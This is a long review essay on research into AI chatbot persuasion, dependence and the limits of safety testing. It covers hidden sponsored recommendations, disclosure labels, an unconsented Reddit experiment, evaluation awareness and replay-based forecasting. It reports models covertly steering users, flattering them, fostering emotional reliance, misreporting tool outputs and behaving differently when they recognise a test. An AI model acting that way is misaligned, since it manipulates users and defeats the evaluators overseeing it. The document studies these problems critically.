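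After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since the people the model had steered valued their books about as much as everyone else did. It also shows that most participants cared little about the books, since more than 60% preferred a dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People are presumably easier to steer when they have no strong preference, unlike a saver who needs her deposit in twelve months.

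Other features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller than it could be. Each time the model searched the catalogue, the software picked the sponsored book at random from the five closest matches, so it may not have been the one that best suited the reader. A real advertiser could match the product to the customer more carefully. The participants had also only just started using the chatbot, whereas the nurse has been confiding in hers.

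### Labels, disclosures and warnings

If people are easier to influence when they don't expect it, telling them what a chatbot is for should reduce its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults. Each talked to the same model, which had the same instructions each time, about one of 60 policies on which earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The third saw the label and a card quoting the model's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

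Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the card. Almost no one learned anything new from the label, since 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. This result is discouraging for the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but the same rule does not require them to explain the chatbot's goal.

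A much vaguer notice may also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a few sentences saying that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general.

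The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of that reduction. Measured in points, the warnings reduced the change by about 2.1, from an average of 8.4 without a warning, which would be a reduction of only a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3). The researchers also point out that it doesn't measure persuasion alone. The model usually argued against the person's initial answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. If some of the change came from this tendency, the warnings removed a larger share of the persuasion than the percentages indicate.

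The labels in the e-book experiment had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, about a sixth of the increase that the instruction to persuade had produced in the chat. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison is not fully randomised, because the researchers ran the labelled version in a separate study two weeks later. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a "Sponsored" label marks the product without exposing how the model argues for it. The quoted instructions and the warning about selective information both concern the arguments. The subject may also matter, because people often have political opinions to defend but seldom have a settled view of an unfamiliar novel.

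The model's instructions were identical in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's three groups, yet it was twice as persuasive when people did not know its purpose. A consent form that announces a study of persuasion could therefore lower the measured effect in other experiments, while one that announces a test of a shopping tool would not. Even the group without a notice knew that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so the effect may be larger than 12.6 points for people who believe they are getting neutral advice.

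Disclosure could also act on the first of the two steps, by stopping people from starting the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure this, because they required everyone to chat for at least two rounds. If customers closed the window after reading that the bank had told its assistant to favour the bond, disclosure would protect them more than the experiment shows.

### A field experiment without consent

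One way to avoid paid and wary participants is to experiment on people who don't know they are being studied. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on Reddit and describe the results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract. They used r/ChangeMyView, the forum from the earlier test of simulated belief change, where posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts with AI-written text, after a researcher had checked each reply for harmful content.

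The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the text of the post. A personalised reply also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's past messages. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas before. The generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for replies by human users. The researchers claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that no user said they suspected a machine had written the comments.

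Unlike participants in a survey experiment, the posters were unpaid, chose their own subjects and could ignore any reply. But they were unusual in having publicly asked strangers to persuade them. The comparison with human users is weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of reply, because the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, however careless, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts in a knockout tournament. The researchers also found that the personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters, which is a fairer comparison.

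The team also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were of similar size and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, counting those posts would reduce the overall success rate from about 15% to 7%. That is still above the human figure, although counting deleted posts might lower that figure as well.

The posters never agreed to take part, and the team planned to tell them only after the experiment. This is an ethical objection to the study, particularly because a model inferred people's ethnicity and politics in order to persuade them. It also limits what the results can establish, because the researchers could not ask posters how strongly they held an opinion beforehand, whether they still held the new one a month later, or whether they had given the delta out of politeness. Other researchers could repeat the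 experiment only by testing more people without their consent. A single unrepeated experiment with one crude outcome is weak evidence that AI surpasses "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

Researchers can get consent without revealing a study's purpose. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, then explained the sponsored books afterwards. These participants know they are in a study and may be more suspicious than most people, but researchers can question them, follow up with them and let them withdraw.

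### Why the effects are hard to see in the world

The experiments consistently show that chatbots can change minds, but some writers doubt that this will matter much. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, adds that changes in self-reported opinions may not last or lead to action. The petition and donation experiments have partly answered the point about action, but only for small acts in paid studies.

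Comparing the laboratory results with public life strengthens the doubt. David Rand, a senior researcher on the studies that Vanguard reports, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention after talking to a persuasive chatbot, though he cautions that an intention is not a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If ordinary conversations worked like the experimental ones, elections and opinion polls should by now show swings that follow chatbot use, and sceptics can reasonably ask where those swings are.

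One reply is that most of these conversations, such as requests for recipes or computer code, have no persuasive aim. When chatbots do sway users' politics, they may push different users in different directions. The lack of a visible swing is therefore good evidence that chatbots are not moving whole electorates the same way, but weak evidence of what a chatbot with a hidden aim could do to its users.

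Another reply is that nobody can see the influence. A misleading poster is visible to journalists and rival parties, but a chatbot's advice usually reaches one person. As Daily Maverick puts it, "Each conversation is private." The companies that run chatbots hold usage records, but outsiders can rarely examine them. This explains why evidence of influence might be missing, but it is not evidence that the influence exists, because the conversations would be just as private if the chatbot were harmless.

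Opinion polls would miss small effects. Two polls would each need about 3.9 million respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 percentage points between them, at the usual 5% significance level. Large polls could detect a shift of 2 points, but they could not show that chatbots had caused it. The absence of a detectable shift in the polls is evidence against the higher of the two population estimates above, but it is not evidence for or against the lower one.

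The last reply is that adoption takes time. In 2025, Chen and colleagues could get hardly anyone to talk to a political chatbot through advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have since begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. This reply is plausible now, but it will get weaker every year that use grows and nobody finds an effect. There is less reason to wait with commercial advice, because the bank's customers already ask its assistant where to put their money, and the bank can see in its accounts what they do next.

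## How the tested system differs from the deployed one

Even if the bank ran its trial on its own customers, using their own money, the result would apply only to the assistant in the trial. The assistant on the bank's website might have longer instructions, a record of what each customer said last month and a synthetic voice, and the model's supplier might have updated the model since the trial. Any of these differences could make the deployed assistant more or less influential than the tested one.

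### Instructions and interface

Researchers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it text directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) audits chatbots this way, with a simulated user and a judge model. Ordinary users go through a website or an app, where the company adds its own system prompt and sometimes filters the messages.

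Leaving out the system prompt can bias a test in either direction. If the bank's real prompt includes an instruction to favour the bond, a test without that prompt makes the assistant look less manipulative than it is in real use. If the prompt instead includes an instruction to mention every charge, the test makes the assistant look more manipulative than it is. The bank can avoid this by testing with its own prompt, but outside researchers rarely know what a company's prompt contains.

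In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour differs between the API and the ChatGPT website. They wrote 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and had a language model play the user for 20 turns. They ran each scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattering the user, reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help.

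GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse on the website. A tester who used only the API would therefore have correctly found GPT-5 safer but overestimated the improvement. The exact ratios are uncertain because each model had only 14 conversations per route and the two graders agreed only moderately.

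Adding a system prompt to the API doesn't necessarily reproduce the product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface, within seconds of each other and with memory and personalisation switched off. API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. The researchers then added publicly circulated system prompts to the API, which changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. Those prompts may have been out of date, and companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model their website uses. Most of the questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the study gives little indication of whether API tests would overstate or understate manipulation.

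### Memory and personalisation

Most scenario tests start with an empty history. A customer who has used the assistant for a year may have told it what she worries about and which arguments she finds convincing. A test without that history could understate what a deceptive assistant can do. Memory can also make an honest assistant more helpful. One that remembers she needs her deposit in twelve months is less likely to recommend the bond by mistake.

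The evidence so far suggests that memory has small effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned some of them to a version that could draw on earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other group. But memory made little difference to how attached they became. It made the chatbot seem about three points more like a friend on a 100-point scale, and had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

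A friendly manner may create much of the same impression of personalisation as memory does. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendlier version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. Knowing the user also added little in the PUPPET experiment on hidden incentives and the Reddit experiment, where the model had a profile of each person. However, none of these studies tested a model that had both a year of a user's private disclosures and an incentive to exploit them.

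### Voice

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far used typed conversations, but people can now talk to many chatbots aloud. Voice might make an assistant more persuasive by making people trust it more, or less persuasive because spoken replies have to be short. AI models lost their lead over elite debaters under limits on length and speed.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), British adults spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model had instructions to hold one of these positions or none, but not to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views instead. The final sample was 616 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model moved opinions 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it held that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it held that one. With no assigned position,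 it still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", so a model can influence people even in a scenario that doesn't steer it.

The researchers also looked for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing the user's opinion without seriously challenging it. A judge model found it in about 90% of the conversations. Users considered those conversations more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable association with how their opinions changed. This is only weak evidence that there is no association, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, which does not rule out an effect as large as that of the model with no assigned position.

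Attrition is another concern. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 (29.2%) are missing from the analysis. Technical trouble probably explains much of the loss, since many of them never opened the voice application and others opened it but had no conversation. Frantzi and colleagues found no significant difference in attrition between the four groups, but the p-value of 0.064 was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison would be biased if people who disliked talking to a machine left the conversation groups while similar people stayed in the control group.

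Every conversation was spoken, so the experiment cannot show whether voice is more persuasive than text. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how voice and text affect emotional dependence, but not persuasion. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. After the researchers adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT, both voice groups were slightly less dependent than the text group.

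Adjusting for time spent may make voice look better than it is. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text, and longer use was associated with greater dependence. If voice increases dependence by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes that effect from the comparison. The voice versions also had different system prompts, so the groups differed in what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded.

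### Updates to the model

A test result can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint (the address and model name to which software sends its requests) twice, two months apart, and found what they call a complete reversal in behaviour. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model in the voice experiment. An old result can be wrong in either direction after an update, since the developer may have fixed the fault or introduced a new one. The bank should record which version it tested and rerun its scenarios after every change it knows about, and at regular intervals to catch changes it doesn't.

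An update can itself harm people who are attached to a chatbot. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark on attachment to chatbots, cites an analysis that documented grief in an online community for people with AI partners when a new version replaced the old one. A trial that keeps the same model throughout cannot detect this harm.

### How long one conversation's effect lasts

An experiment that asks for opinions only right after a chat cannot show whether those opinions last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot argued for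 leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven people returned for a follow-up after 14 to 16 days.

The table shows their average ratings for the scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency, and for the neutral ones.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
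| Neutral chatbot | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The change lasted, but the evidence does not support the claim that it grew stronger. Teng and colleagues base that claim on larger effect sizes at follow-up, but the 0.17-point difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Ratings of the neutral scenarios fell by the same amount over those two weeks.

Another problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate a second time, so drift could explain the change in ratings. The neutral scenarios are a poor check on this because their average rating started close to the middle. The researchers say that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

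In the larger studies of college fees and expert persuaders, by contrast, most of the effect was gone at follow-up weeks or months later. The subject may explain some of the difference, since people hear new arguments about public policy but are unlikely to hear more about an invented manager and his relative.

### Influence that builds up over weeks

How long an effect lasts is especially important when people return to the same assistant. Suppose each conversation raises a saver's opinion of the bond by one point, and a fraction r of the accumulated change survives until the next conversation. After n conversations, the total change is

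1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If each conversation with an AI raises a user's opinion by one point, the total rise after 20 conversations depends on how much of the change lasts from one conversation to the next. It is 2.0 points if half lasts and 8.8 points if nine-tenths does. A test of one conversation would find a one-point rise in both cases. Real effects may not add up this regularly, because people can become more trusting or learn to discount what they hear.

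Dependence is even harder to detect in one session. A companion chatbot might end every evening by saying that it looks forward to tomorrow. A judge model would rate each message harmless, even if the user had stopped calling her friends by the end of the month. To detect that change, researchers have to follow the user over time as well as read the replies.

Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week study using five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging in style from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They made these versions by altering the model's internal activity as it generated text. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended ("separation distress") and how much they relied on the chatbot. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

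The warm versions increased separation distress by 6.0 points out of 100 and reliance by 2.7, compared with the cold ones. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while the gap in separation distress grew. A single-session test would have detected the appeal but not the growing attachment. After the month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

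In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. One conversation with a warm version did not detectably increase their wish for future AI companionship, while a month of conversations raised it by 5.8 points. This fits the idea that the effect needs repetition, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The timing also differed, because the month-long group talked to the chatbot until the end, while the single-conversation group had not used it for a month.

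Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is below the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated (about 68% wanted it more and 41% liked it less). The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase).

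The ChatGPT trial measured dependence more directly, with a questionnaire about distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot. Scores were low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were more dependent and lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for their initial scores. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so growing loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT caused the slight overall fall in loneliness over the month. In the seven-day study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell in the control group too.

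*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that gives some reason to doubt that companion chatbots are especially addictive. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

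Three or four weeks may still be too short, and assigned daily sessions differ from a habit someone chooses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but only 439 people answered the second survey and the study did not randomly assign people to use the service, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the decline.

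### Models that recognise a test

The differences described so far would exist even if the model behaved identically in tests and in real use. It may behave differently, because some models can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model can recognize a scenario as a test if, for example, the user has exactly two options, states every relevant fact and mentions her brother's advice at a convenient moment.

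A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. It may also behave worse, if it treats an obviously invented saver as part of a game and manipulates her more freely. Or it may not change its behaviour at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) therefore distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it whether the conversation is one. But the question itself may prompt the thought, so, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer does not show whether the model had recognised the test while it was replying to the user.

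Another method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this kind of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Such figures are a lower bound because, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and developers often let outsiders see only part of the reasoning.

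To detect unstated awareness, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This shows that the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what the model writes.

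#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Measuring how much awareness of a test changes behaviour requires an experiment. Suppose the bank's assistant remarks that it may be in a test in 20 of 100 runs, and misleads the saver in none of those but in 15% of the rest, so the overall rate is 12%. If the remark caused the good behaviour, the rate without awareness would be 15%. But the assistant may have made the remark in the runs where the saver asked the most pointed questions, and those questions may have kept it honest. To separate the two explanations, the testers would need to insert or delete the remark in otherwise identical runs, or alter the internal activity that goes with it.

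Experiments that manipulate a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of models with publicly available weights. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

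These experiments concern covert actions, harmful requests and similar misconduct, so they do not show whether a model flatters users less or encourages less dependence when it recognises a test. Even so, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

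## Checking scenario results against real use

Once the bank's assistant is live, the bank can see how it treats customers from records of their conversations and of where the money went. Evaluators can use these records to count a behaviour in real conversations, test a new model on those conversations, weight scenario results by how people use the product, or check a prediction against what happens. Only the last of these can show whether the assistant changed what customers do.

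### Counting behaviour in usage records

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find those that could disempower people. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe.

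| Potential for distorting | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to it |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different parts of life |

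They also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: the user treats the assistant as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, relies on it, or is personally vulnerable.

To protect privacy, the team used Clio, a tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only totals and summaries. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model rated the rest and described the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

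The most common severe risk was distortion of beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate of severe belief distortion risk as Claude, about 76,000 conversations a day would carry that risk.

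About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software development accounted for roughly 40% of use.

The summaries are useful to scenario writers. Beliefs were most often at risk because the assistant enthusiastically agreed with something the user already suspected, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for this agreement and built on it, so the conversation escalated, in some groups over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A six-turn scenario in which the assistant has something to sell would miss this pattern.

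#### Trends

Ordinary Claude conversations are deleted after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People may have begun to use Claude for riskier subjects, but that can't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. New models came out at about the same time, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

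Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company therefore can't rely on customer satisfaction to detect this kind of influence.

#### What the counts leave out

The study covers one provider, whose models and customers both differ from other companies'. It also treats each conversation separately. Someone who asks about the same partner every night for a month appears as thirty unconnected conversations, so growing dependence is hard to see. The study also has no record of what happens after a conversation ends. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, they found signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their values, such as sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. They consider these figures a probable lower bound,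 because most people who regret taking advice don't return to say so.

That is plausible, but the judge model's errors can raise such small figures as well as lower them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had been misled. The reported accuracy check doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

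Another advantage of a scenario test is that its designer knows the facts. If the bank's assistant leaves out the charge for early closure, a judge given the product terms can spot the omission. A judge reading millions of unrelated conversations doesn't have those terms, so the reply looks like good advice. Usage records are therefore more useful for detecting flattery and delegation, which are visible in the text, than for detecting concealment.

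Finally, usage records have no control group. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

Records of real use can show how often a situation arises, which scenario tests don't measure. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. People pushed back against Claude's answer in 21% of the guidance conversations about relationships and in an average of 15% in other areas, so guidance conversations with pushback made up about 1% of all conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Some of this difference may come from the subject, since relationship conversations had both more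 pushback and more sycophancy. The pressure that ImpactBench applies to almost every target model is therefore uncommon in real use, although it seems to accompany the failures it is meant to provoke.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Usage records describe models already in use. To learn about a model before release, developers can cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data. A judge model checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

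Here r(X→Y) is the share of failures when the new model X answers conversations taken from the old model Y. The forecast is that r(X), the failure rate after release, will equal r(X→Y). Testers don't have to invent users or decide which situations matter, because a random sample of real conversations contains those situations in their usual proportions. The new model also has few clues that it is being tested, since the user's messages are real.

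The researchers compared forecasts with observed rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the first two in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts in advance and revised them after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to predict whether 300 or 900 of a bank's customers will be affected.

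The forecasts were more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts selected because they drew bad replies in the past, which is similar to how many scenario suites are built. In the 13 cases where both methods covered a behaviour and its rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and the selected prompts in seven.

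Replay did less well against a method that takes much less work, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those categories, but they can't tell beforehand which ones they are.

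The table shows six of the 20 categories, including those closest to influence and the worst miss. The figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
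| Stating facts its own reasoning marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting what its tools had returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using web search as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misreporting tools was very accurate. But replay predicted that encouragement of emotional reliance would fall slightly, and it rose by a factor of two and a half. The forecast for reinforcing delusions was wrong in the same direction. These two behaviours are the closest in the study to influence, and assuming no change would have been more accurate for both.

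Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay setup had copied ChatGPT perfectly, the replay rate, r(5.4→5.4), would have matched the production rate. It did not for the behaviours with the largest errors, which suggests that those errors came from differences in the setup, such as how the software generated replies, rather than from changes in what users were asking. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so most of the problem may be fixable.

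Replay is also limited as a test of influence because it produces only one new reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. Replay therefore can't show a model gradually making itself indispensable over the course of a conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts on average across many behaviours, though it might still help for emotional reliance.

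The forecasts also predict the judge's labels, and the same judge labels both the replayed and the real conversations. If it misses concealed charges in both, the forecast will match the outcome, but both will undercount those charges. Replay also needs enormous samples to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, which is a long-standing argument for testing extreme scenarios.

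#### Selected conversations and public ones

Anthropic also replays conversations, but to test whether a known fault has become less common under pressure. It took guidance conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button, and had newer models continue them. This is a deliberately hard test, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Because every conversation in the sample already contained sycophancy, the results can't be used to estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary conversations.

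Outside evaluators seldom have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the replay method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. For three of the models, the predictions were off by roughly a factor of three on average, but the errors varied widely, with 95% of the predictions falling within a factor of 11. When they ranked the models on each behaviour, the public and private rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

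About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The collection is therefore a reasonable source of quick questions but a poor one for studying how people confide in an AI over a month.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared how replay and scenario testing rank models. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge looked for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that generates wholly artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This is encouraging for scenario tests, but the researchers suggest that both scores may reflect how well-made a model is in general. Models may also rank differently on a specific behaviour, such as guilt-tripping, than on misbehaviour overall.

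Evaluators who want a full conversation can take only the user's task from real use and have a simulator start a new conversation, as Liu and colleagues did. The bank could do the same with its own records. The new model would then shape the conversation from the beginning, but the simulated user's faults would again affect the results.

### Reweighting to the actual mix of uses

A bank that has already run a scenario test need not throw it away because the scenarios are unrepresentative. It can correct for the mix. Suppose the assistant misleads customers in 40% of scenarios where they press for an immediate decision, 10% where they compare products calmly, and 5% where they ask a routine question about an account. With equal weights, the average is (40 + 10 + 5) ÷ 3 = 18.3%. But suppose the bank's records show that these uses make up 1%, 19% and 80% of conversations. The expected rate is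 then

0.01 × 40% + 0.19 × 10% + 0.80 × 5% = 0.4% + 1.9% + 4.0% = 6.3%.

In 100,000 conversations, the assistant would mislead about 6,300 customers, 4,000 of whom would have asked a routine question. The most alarming scenarios account for only 400. They still matter, because a customer who locks up her deposit under pressure may lose far more than one who gets a wrong answer about opening hours. The weights reflect only how often each use occurs, so they leave out this difference in harm.

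Reweighting also changes how testers should divide their conversations among the kinds of use. With 100 independent conversations for each kind, the weighted rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the routine questions. Using about 220 of the 300 conversations for routine questions, 72 for comparisons and six for pressured decisions would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. A suite designed to find failures generally concentrates on pressured decisions instead.

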